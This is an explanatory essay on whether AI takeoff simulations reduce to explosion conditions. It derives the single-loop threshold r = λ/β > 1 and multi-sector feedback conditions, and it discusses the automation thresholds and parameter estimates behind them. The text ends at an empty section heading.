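# Can AI takeoff simulations be reduced to a formula for when growth explodes?

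## What does a takeoff simulation compute, and what is an explosion condition?

A takeoff simulation is a computer model of how fast artificial intelligence would advance once AI systems carry out AI research themselves. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing part of that research to far exceeding human researchers. All such models contain a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. This loop might make progress faster and faster, or it might speed progress up for a while and then weaken as the easy discoveries run out. In the simplest models, a short inequality between two or three parameters determines which of these happens, without any need to run the simulation. An inequality that determines whether growth eventually accelerates without limit is called an explosion condition.

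### From Good's argument to five outputs

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the loop to the literature in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

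"Unquestionably" is too strong for the premises. If every machine can design a better one, a sequence of better machines follows, but it could continue indefinitely without an explosion if the improvements shrink or each takes longer to find than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Takeoff models replace "equal" with an adjustable number and also model how long the improvements take.

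Small instances of the loop already exist. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI has found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and that it now helps write the code of new AI systems. Nobody has yet observed the loop running without people, which is the case the models are meant to cover.

A takeoff simulation may report up to five things about that stretch: whether growth explodes; when it does, either as a calendar date or as a time after some milestone such as full automation of research; how fast AI improves along the way, for instance how many years of progress at today's pace fit into one year; how far the process goes before it runs into a limit; and a probability for any of these. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide the subject in a similar way in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI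 Progress Accelerate?* They separate how suddenly AI takes over from humans, how large the initial speed-up is, whether progress then accelerates, how high its rate peaks and where it levels off, and they treat acceleration as a question that can be answered without the other four. An explosion condition determines whether progress accelerates. It does not determine where progress levels off, and on its own it gives no date.

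The abstract of a more recent economics paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives both an explosion condition and a simulation result. The condition, stated in words, is that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the feedback loops overcomes diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

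To produce a figure like "six years", the modeller first writes equations for how each quantity changes. A small model may have only one quantity, the efficiency of AI software, while a larger one may add computing power, research staff, money, and the share of research tasks that AI can do. The modeller then calibrates the model by choosing parameter values, using data where they exist and judgement where they do not. The program begins with the starting values, calculates how much each quantity changes over a short interval, adds the change, and repeats. Suppose software efficiency starts at 1 and grows by 5% in the first month. The program moves it to 1.05, recalculates the growth rate at that level, gets perhaps 5.02%, and moves it to about 1.103. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a curve of efficiency over time. To estimate a probability with a Monte Carlo run, the modeller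 repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time with parameter values drawn at random from stated ranges, and counts how often the event of interest occurs.

A step-by-step simulation can't reach infinity, because a finite number of finite steps adds up to something finite. The modeller instead stops the run at some high threshold. One has to go back to the equations to find out whether the curve was heading to infinity or was only very steep.

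### Deriving the condition

The derivation starts from a law of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses, the law is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive a researcher is.

The duplication exponent, λ, measures how much the rate of progress rises when more people work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. Researchers repeat each other's work and get in each other's way, so λ is normally below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

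Diminishing returns enter through β, which measures how strongly each advance makes the next one harder to find. Dividing both sides of the law by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(−β) when the research staff is fixed. If β = 0.5, each doubling of technology then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.5), a fall of 29%. Under this law, a constant number of human researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology has nonetheless grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown.

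AI changes where the researchers come from. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power yields. Let C be the computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the research, then

L = C · A

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

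dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Technology now appears on the right-hand side twice over, once because it supplies the labour and once because it makes further progress harder, and the exponent 1 + λ − β combines the two. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Hold C fixed. Everything in front of A is then a constant, and the growth rate can change only through A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, it falls. If they are equal, it stays where it is. The requirement that λ exceed β is the same as the requirement that λ/β exceed 1, and the ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. So the explosion condition for a single software loop is

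r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r = λ/β is more useful than the difference λ − β, though either would give the condition, because r also has a meaning when humans do the research. If research staff grows at a steady percentage rate, technology can grow steadily too only if the gain from extra staff exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. This happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. Cumulative research then grows at the same rate as the staff, so r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which one can try to estimate from past data. The ratio also makes the condition more intuitive. For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, research labour must grow 1/r times as fast as technology. Inside the automated loop, research labour grows exactly as fast as technology, because technology supplies it. When r is above 1,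 that is faster than steady growth requires, so growth accelerates.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, while here r means λ/β. Both cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth explodes, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. A reader who uses one paper's value of r in another paper's formulas will get the wrong speed.

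### Two worked cases

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI research labour, which by itself multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. It also makes further progress harder, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7% for each doubling of software efficiency.

If λ stays at 0.6 but β is 0.75, then r = 0.8. The labour effect is still 1.52, but the difficulty effect is now 0.59, so their product is 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90. Each doubling therefore lowers the growth rate by about 10%.

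| Doublings of A so far | Growth rate at r = 1.2 (start = 1) | Growth rate at r = 0.8 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.13 |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient. The growth rate has only doubled in the explosive case, and has fallen to about a third of its starting value in the other. During the first few doublings, the difference between the two cases is small enough that ordinary measurement error could hide it.

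The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates or slows, but how strongly it does so depends on the difference λ − β. With no duplication of effort (λ = 1) and β = 0.83, r is 1.2 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 12%. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is also 1.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by less than 4%.

In this model the growth rate either rises from the start or never rises. There is no transient phase because A is the only variable that changes and the exponents are fixed. A Monte Carlo simulation also adds no information about whether growth explodes, because the share of runs that explode is the share of draws in which λ exceeds β. Larger models are not this simple, and the rest of the comparison between formulas and simulations depends on how much of the simplicity remains.

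### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In the software loop, this happens only when r = 1. Economists call this a knife-edge case because there is no particular reason for λ and β to be equal. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests one way growth might stay exponential anyway. People might put up barriers when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

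Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. World population grew this way for a long time. Davidson and colleagues' note on acceleration puts it at about 200 million people in the year 0. The first doubling from there took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The explanation is a feedback loop like the AI one. More people grow more food and also find better ways of growing it, which supports more people.

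Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, a mathematical singularity. It occurs in the software loop when the doubling times add up to a finite total. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 93.3% as long as the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, infinitely many doublings take 1 + 0.933 + 0.871 + …, or about 15 units.

At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last and the total time grows without bound, so there is no date at which software efficiency becomes infinite. This case is usually called a "fizzle", which can mislead because efficiency still grows without limit in the equation. It grows roughly as the 6.7th power of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential but much faster than linear growth. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software still improves about thirtyfold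 in a little under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement of leading systems from all causes combined.

In Jones's law, any super-exponential path is also hyperbolic. This is true of power laws, but not of all feedback. Ord shows this by writing the loop as dA/dt = f(A), for a general function f, and asking how long A takes to reach infinity. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. Provided that f stays positive, a singularity exists if this integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for f(A) = A · log A, even though the percentage growth rate in the second case, log A, rises forever. That growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, and A is still finite at every date.

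Ord calls this in-between zone narrow and observes that any extra duplication or difficulty could push the loop out of it. But he also describes a mechanism that would produce it. If A is the number of AI researchers, and weak spillovers between them make each one's contribution proportional to log A, their total contribution is proportional to A · log A. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids the infinity. The inference from "accelerates without limit" to "has a singularity" therefore depends on a functional form that researchers chose partly for convenience. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

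### Forty years of the same threshold

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put a loop of this sort into equations and solved them. His loop runs through hardware and spending. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

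dc/dt = R · x, and d(ln x)/dt = a · c

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending times computing power per dollar. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a to 0.1733 so that a community of the original size would halve computing costs every four years. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and c goes to infinity at a finite time. This takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time less than five times as long, and c still reaches infinity at any positive level of spending.

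That last result is unsurprising because the second equation, unlike Jones's law, has no term for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's notation, β is 0 and λ is 1, so r is infinite and the model always produces an explosion. Solomonoff took such infinities to mark the point where equations stop being valid. He conceded that infinity "is a bit high", but thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely.

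Yudkowsky gives prominence to the possibility that growth does not explode. He called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more cognitive ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky then sketched an "intelligence fizzle" with k below 1, a slow "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an explosion with k far above 1.

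The thresholds for k and r are different. A chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which the software loop already does at r = 1. Yudkowsky's fizzle also has a ceiling, while growth under Jones's law with r below 1 continues without one, at a slowing percentage rate. His fizzle rests on the argument that returns are logarithmic, so that work w buys an improvement of log(w), reinvestment buys log(w + log(w)), and the sequence quickly levels off. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy. He proposed that each side of the debate next write its return curve down formally, so that historical evidence could count against it.

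In a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones examined Good's claim with an equation in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability already accumulated. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on one parameter for returns to scale. Growth decays towards zero if returns are decreasing, and capability reaches infinity in finite time if they are increasing. This parameter has the same role as the combined exponent 1 + λ − β, but an exponent alone gives little indication of where to look for its value.

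Forethought restated the threshold in terms of r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, which research statistics can help estimate. In its toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes eighteen papers and four and a half months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series is over after eight months. The threshold is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to r = 1. Tripling gives an r of about 0.63, and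 a factor of 1.5 gives about 1.7. After an allowance for fixed hardware, the report's central range for r is 0.5 to 2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

### What the derivation assumes

The step L = C · A includes no human labour, so it holds only once AI can do every task in AI research. Forethought applies it only from that point on. While humans still do some tasks that AI cannot, research labour does not scale with software efficiency in this way, so the inequality does not directly apply to the period before full automation.

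The same step treats better software as equivalent to more researchers, not smarter ones. Ord therefore says the model strictly describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. Forethought handles this by defining a doubling of software to include any capability improvement that raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition leaves the algebra unchanged, but it makes it necessary to measure how many doublings a capability improvement is worth, which is difficult.

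Holding computing power fixed is a deliberate simplification that isolates the software loop. In practice companies would keep adding chips, which greatly changes the fizzle case. If C grows at a steady percentage rate and r is below 1, the growth rate of software no longer falls toward zero. It settles where the boost from new chips offsets the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find, which for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75 is four times the growth rate of computing power. The fizzle therefore depends on a fixed stock of chips, so Forethought treats an intelligence explosion as more likely once hardware can grow. However, chips are also needed to run experiments. If labour multiplies while experiments do not, the loop may stall for lack of results, and the basic law has no term for that.

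The derivation also holds the exponents constant, however many doublings the process runs. Trammell (2026) disputes this assumption for λ in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether there were a hundred or a billion to begin with, so enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing and recombining work, and those tools are themselves a product of research.

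The explosion condition depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, r above 1 still means an explosion, as usual. If they lag behind labour but outpace the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, too, r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient, and completing the condition requires an extra parameter that Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

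The derivation also treats time as continuous, so every gain in software immediately feeds back into research. Real gains arrive when someone finishes training a new system or deploys a new method. Ord argues that whether a true singularity is possible depends on the generation time, which is how long one turn of this feedback loop takes. If the generation time is fixed, growth can still accelerate but cannot become infinite in a finite time.

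Finally, the equation puts no upper limit on A, though no one in the debate seems to believe that A can rise forever. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. In the note by Davidson and colleagues, acceleration is always one stretch of an S-curve. As a technology nears its limits, r falls below 1 and growth stops speeding up. At the limit r would be 0, since further work would yield nothing. In practice, then, "r > 1" means that progress is accelerating now and will keep accelerating until r drops to 1. How much progress that allows depends on how far the technology is from its limits. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, since humans are only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Ord adds that a hyperbola that fits for only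 a short time may still fit over an enormous range of capability, because so much of its rise comes at the end.

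## Can one condition cover several feedback loops at once?

The inequality r > 1 covers only the software loop, but a real takeoff would have others. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and both raise the output of the economy, which pays for more chips. Modellers often give this interaction as a reason to simulate, and large simulations such as Epoch AI's GATE update many of these quantities together at each time step. With four variables that affect each other, whether growth explodes might seem to depend on where each one starts and which one moves first.

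In the 2026 economics paper whose abstract gives the six-year singularity, Davidson and colleagues treat the loops as an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They derive a single inequality for the whole network in only a few lines of algebra, most of which deal with the two-sector case.

### Two sectors that help each other

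Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the quality of chips, measured as the computation that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Each sector has its own diminishing returns, β_S and β_H. Let φ_S measure how much better chips speed up software research, and φ_H how much better software speeds up chip research. With a constant human staff,

growth rate of S = a · S^(−β_S) · H^(φ_S)

growth rate of H = b · H^(−β_H) · S^(φ_H)

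where a and b are constants. As in Jones's law, neither sector could sustain exponential growth alone.

Call the two growth rates g_S and g_H. Every 1% gain in software lowers g_S by β_S percent, and every 1% gain in chip quality raises it by φ_S percent. So g_S rises when φ_S · g_H exceeds β_S · g_S. By the same reasoning, g_H rises when φ_H · g_S exceeds β_H · g_H. Both growth rates rise together only if the ratio g_S/g_H lies above β_H/φ_H and below φ_S/β_S. There is room between those two bounds only if

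β_S · β_H < φ_S · φ_H

This is the two-sector explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues: growth explodes if the spillovers, multiplied together, outweigh the diminishing returns, multiplied together.

The ratio of the two growth rates approaches (β_H + φ_S)/(β_S + φ_H) over time, whatever their initial values. This limit lies between the two bounds exactly when the inequality holds.

Because the condition compares products, a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. For example, if β_S = 0.5 and φ_S = 0.2, chips help software research much less than software's own diminishing returns hold it back. But if chip research has β_H = 0.2 and φ_H = 0.6, the product of the βs is 0.10 and the product of the φs is 0.12, so growth still explodes.

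### The feedback matrix

Products of pairs become unmanageable with four or five sectors. The standard tool is a matrix, which here is a table of multipliers. Each row stands for a sector that receives help, and each column for a sector that gives it. Each entry is the percentage by which the receiving sector can grow, without its growth rate slowing, for each 1% gain in the helping sector.

In the example above, a 1% gain in chip quality supports a gain of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4% in software, and a 1% gain in software supports a gain of 0.6/0.2 = 3% in chip quality. So the table is:

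| | from software | from chips |
|---|---|---|
| to software | 0 | 0.4 |
| to chips | 3 | 0 |

A 1% gain in chips supports a 0.4% gain in software, which in turn supports a 1.2% gain in chips. The gain grows by a factor of 1.2 over these two steps, or by √1.2 ≈ 1.095 per step. This per-step factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular pattern of gains without changing its proportions. Here the pattern is gains of 0.365% in software and 1% in chips, which become 0.4% and 1.095% after one step. A table of any size with no negative entries has such a pattern. With one fully automated sector, the table has a single entry, r, which is also its eigenvalue.

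Below 1, the feedback amplifies outside influences but cannot sustain itself. If the human workforce is constant, percentage growth rates fall towards zero. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the network settles into balanced growth, where everything grows at a constant rate. At exactly 1, a constant workforce sustains steady exponential growth, while a growing workforce makes the growth rate rise, though without a singularity. Above 1, growth rates rise without limit even if the workforce is constant, and under power laws like these they reach infinity at a finite date.

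The eigenvalue describes only the long run, so it doesn't capture transients that a simulation would show. A single loop has no transient, but two sectors can produce one. Suppose both values of β are 0.5 and both values of φ are 0.6, so the condition holds (0.25 < 0.36). Software starts out growing at 40% a year and chips at 10%. Software's growth rate falls at first because software is advancing too fast for chips to offset its diminishing returns. The sum of the two growth rates drops from 50% to about 45% over a little more than three years before it starts to climb. Someone watching the data during those years would see a slowdown in a system that is going to explode.

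### From spillovers to automation

The φ terms are abstract, and nobody has a direct measurement of them. Automation gives them a concrete meaning. Define AI labour as the research and other work that AI systems can do. It is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the stock of machines K:

AI labour = S · H · K

Let f_S be the share of tasks in software research that AI does, and f_H the same share for chip research. If a constant number of humans do the remaining tasks, a 1% rise in AI labour raises the total research input in software by f_S percent. That raises software's growth rate by f_S · λ_S percent, where λ_S is the duplication exponent.

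AI labour contains both S and H, so better software now helps software research as well as chip research. This cancels part of software's diminishing returns and leaves a net drag of β_S − f_S · λ_S. The help that software gets from chips is f_S · λ_S. The terms for hardware look the same. With K fixed, the two-sector condition becomes

(β_S − f_S · λ_S) · (β_H − f_H · λ_H) < f_S · λ_S · f_H · λ_H

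Multiplying out the left side produces a term that cancels the right side. Dividing what remains by β_S · β_H, and writing r for λ/β in each sector, gives

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

The condition is now a sum instead of a comparison of products. Each sector contributes its returns to research, weighted by how much of that research AI does. Rewriting the condition this way assumes that both net drags are positive. If one is negative, that sector explodes on its own, and the sum exceeds 1 anyway.

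*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a related inequality for algorithmic efficiency, in which the product of three factors must exceed 1. The factors are the return to R&D (r in Jones's notation), the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If research effort responds in proportion to the share of automated tasks, and capabilities respond one for one to efficiency, the product is f_S · r_S, the software term alone. But the last factor need not be 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised capabilities by only 0.8%, the product for fully automated research with r = 1.2 would be 0.96, which is below the threshold. Forethought's definition of a software doubling already includes this factor in r.

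So the links along one loop multiply, while loops that share the same AI labour add up.

### Adding the loop through money

The stock of machines K also grows, because people invest part of what the economy produces. In the economic feedback loop, more AI labour raises output, and higher output pays for more machines for AI to run on. This loop doesn't require any scientific discovery.

Including it requires output Y and the general level of technology A, which stands for productivity outside AI and chips. Let f_A be AI's share of the tasks in the research that raises A, and f_Y its share of the tasks in producing ordinary goods and services. Let α be capital's share of income, so labour's share is 1 − α. Write G for the growth rate of AI labour, and g for the growth rates of everything else.

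On a path of steady growth driven by AI labour alone, each technology grows at its returns to research times the growth of its research input:

g_S = r_S · f_S · G

g_H = r_H · f_H · G

g_A = r_A · f_A · G

Output grows with general technology, with the stock of machines, and with the labour that goes into production:

g_Y = g_A + α · g_K + (1 − α) · f_Y · G

If people save a constant share of output, the stock of machines ends up growing as fast as output does. Setting g_K equal to g_Y and solving gives

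g_K = f_Y · G + g_A/(1 − α)

AI labour is the product of S, H and K, so its growth rate G is g_S + g_H + g_K. Adding up the pieces, the growth in AI labour that comes back round the loops is G multiplied by

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α)

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is that this sum exceeds 1, so that growth in AI labour feeds back to produce even more growth in AI labour. The sum is also the largest eigenvalue of the full feedback matrix, and has this simple form because every loop passes through AI labour.

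The term f_Y represents the economic loop, in which automated production builds machines that do more production. It has no r factor because it involves no research. The terms f_S · r_S and f_H · r_H represent the software and hardware loops. The last term represents research in the rest of the economy. It is divided by 1 − α because higher productivity raises output, which raises investment, which raises output again. With a labour share (1 − α) of 0.6, this multiplies the effect of general research by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

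Two familiar results are special cases. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to r_S > 1, as for the single loop. If AI does all production and no research, the sum is exactly 1. Machines then build machines at a constant rate, and the economy grows exponentially while technology stays fixed.

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues put r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and the labour share at 0.6. The last term of the condition is then (0.32/0.6)f_A, or about 0.53f_A. Each threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the coefficients for the automated sectors.

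- If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the coefficients add up to 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53 = 7.53, and the threshold is 1/7.53, or 13%.
- In software and hardware research only, it is 1/6, or 17%.
- In hardware research only, it is 1/5, or 20%.
- In software research only, it is 1/1, or about 100%.

Automating general research alone never suffices, since even complete automation contributes only 0.53.

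These percentages are lower than most people would guess, since discussion of intelligence explosions has centred on fully automating software research. In this model, AI that did a fifth of the work of improving chips would set off an explosion by itself, while AI that did all of the work of improving software would only just do so. Chips require less automation because r_H is so large. Each doubling of cumulative chip research has produced about five doublings of chip quality, so even a modest increase in research input improves chips a lot.

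Growth can already be fast at 12%, just below the 13% threshold. Suppose that the human workforce grows by 1% a year. Humans still do a share 1 − f of the tasks in every activity, so their growth feeds into each loop from outside, and the feedback amplifies it. When the sum in the condition, X, is below 1, the long-run growth rate of AI labour is (7.53 − X)/(1 − X) percent a year.

| Share of tasks AI does, everywhere | Sum X | Long-run growth of AI labour per year |
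|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 27% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 69% |
| 13.3% or more | 1 or more | no steady rate |

Growth becomes very fast before it becomes explosive, and just above the threshold it accelerates only weakly, as in the single loop when r barely exceeds 1. Two economies at 12% and 14% automation could therefore look alike for a long time, even though only the second meets the condition for explosive growth. For a forecast of the next decade, how far an economy is from the threshold may matter more than which side it is on.

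### What makes the algebra work

The derivation needs constant exponents, and three assumptions supply them.

The matrix holds the shares f_S, f_H, f_A and f_Y fixed. In a real takeoff they would rise as AI learned to do more tasks, which is another feedback loop that the matrix leaves out. This makes the test conservative in one respect, because every share enters the sum with a positive sign and rising automation can only increase the sum. An economy that fails the test with today's shares may pass it with the shares of five years later. The formula can be evaluated at any set of shares, but it doesn't give the date when AI will reach them. A simulation that models the spread of automation can at least estimate that date.

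Tasks also have to substitute for one another fairly easily. The algebra above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that a 1% rise in AI labour always raises the input by f percent, however much AI labour there already is. If the elasticity were lower, the tasks that humans still do would become a tighter bottleneck as AI labour grew, and f would have to be replaced by a weight that shrinks with that growth. According to their abstract, Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough.

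The remaining assumption is that people save and invest a constant share of output, and split their machines and staff between activities in constant proportions. The level of saving does not affect the threshold. Doubling the saving rate doubles investment at a given level of output, so everything happens sooner, but it multiplies the equation for K by a constant and does not change the exponents. A falling saving rate would change the threshold only if it kept falling towards zero as the economy grew, rather than levelling off above zero.

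### How much rests on the figure for chips

Two thirds of the total of 7.53 comes from r_H = 5, a value that goes back to one case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). In that paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. For chips, they measured progress by Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1971, which is a growth rate of 35% a year. They measured research effort as an "effective" number of researchers, calculated by dividing the total R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

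The ratio of the two growth rates, 35/6.8, gives an r_H of about 5. Bloom and colleagues report the inverse, a β of 0.2, assuming λ is 1. They also repeat their calculations with λ at 3/4 to allow for duplicated effort. This lowers the estimate of β in the same proportion, so the ratio λ/β does not change. The ratio can therefore be estimated without knowing λ, which helps because Bloom and colleagues find no consensus on λ's value.

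The most optimistic number in the model, the one for chips, comes from a paper by Bloom and colleagues that is famous for showing that ideas are getting harder to find. In chips, the output of each researcher, measured as a contribution to percentage growth, fell by a factor of 18. It fell because research effort grew so quickly, but chip density rose by far more than research effort did. By the measure that matters for the feedback loop, semiconductors have the mildest diminishing returns of the fields in which Bloom and colleagues find diminishing returns at all. For crop yields, seven of their eight estimates of β lie between 2.5 and 7.2, which implies an r between 0.14 and 0.4. The eighth, for cotton, is negative because research productivity rose. For the whole US economy, they find a β of 3.4, or an r of 0.29, close to the 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use for r_A.

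The value of r_H for chips also depends on whose research is counted, and Bloom and colleagues try several approaches. If they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, research effort grows by 4.8% a year and r_H is 7.3. A broader count gives 7.6% a year and an r_H of 4.6. If they count Intel alone, effort grows by 13.6% a year and r_H drops to 2.6. Intel is a poor stand-in for the industry, since it accounted for just 0.4% of semiconductor R&D in 1971 and much of its later growth came from starting so small. But 2.6 is still useful as a stress test, because other doubts about r_H lead to about the same value.

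One such doubt is that the model needs computation per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure transistors per chip. If useful computation per dollar had improved at half the pace of transistor density, r_H would be about 2.6. Another is that advances in fields such as materials science may have helped chip makers, as Bloom and colleagues point out. They rightly say that such spillovers do not threaten their finding of falling research productivity, but spillovers do matter for r_H. Some of the 35% would then belong to research outside the semiconductor industry, and automating chip research would not multiply that part. Correcting for either problem would lower r_H, and so would a slowdown of Moore's law as chips approach physical limits.

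The thresholds respond as follows, with all other values unchanged:

| r_H | Basis | Everywhere | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Semiconductor patents as weights | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 5 | Davidson and colleagues | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 2.6 | Intel alone, or half the pace of progress | 19% | 28% | 38% |
| 1 | Hypothetical: same as software | 28% | 50% | 100% |

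The threshold for hardware alone is 1/r_H, so halving r_H doubles it. The threshold for automation everywhere rises by less than half, because it also depends on the other feedback loops. The claim that AI need only do a fifth of chip research is therefore about as uncertain as r_H. The claim that partial automation across the whole economy could be enough is more robust, because even at r_H = 1, AI would need to do less than a third of all tasks.

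The figure for the rest of the economy is also open to dispute, but it has little effect on the threshold. A study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), finds that the returns to R&D have risen sharply. It attributes the stagnation of overall productivity to faster obsolescence, as new products displace older ones sooner. If that is right, an aggregate estimate of r_A mixes the difficulty of finding ideas with the speed at which they lose their value. More AI research might well speed up obsolescence too, in which case the low aggregate figure would still be the right one to use. Even if r_A were twice as high, the threshold for automation everywhere would fall only from 13% to 12%.

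If AI did every task in every sector, growth would explode whatever the value of r_H, because full automation of production already brings the sum to 1 and any positive returns to research push it higher. The value of r_H matters in mixed cases, such as the one Davidson and colleagues simulate, with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. If "elsewhere" means production, chip research and general research, then with r_H at 5 these sectors contribute 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53), or about 0.33. The condition then holds for any r_S above 0.67, whereas the software loop alone would need an r_S above 1. The threshold is 0.79 with r_H at 2.6, and 0.87 with r_H at 1. A small amount of automation outside software thus lowers the r_S required by between an eighth and a third. More of Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 then meets the condition, though the bottom of the range still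 does not.

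## Do bottlenecks overturn the condition or become part of it?

The low thresholds of the network condition, such as 13% automation across the economy, depend on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between AI work and human work. Many economists think σ is lower. If AI writes the code but a person still has to choose which experiment to run, faster coding soon stops helping.

### How high the ceiling is

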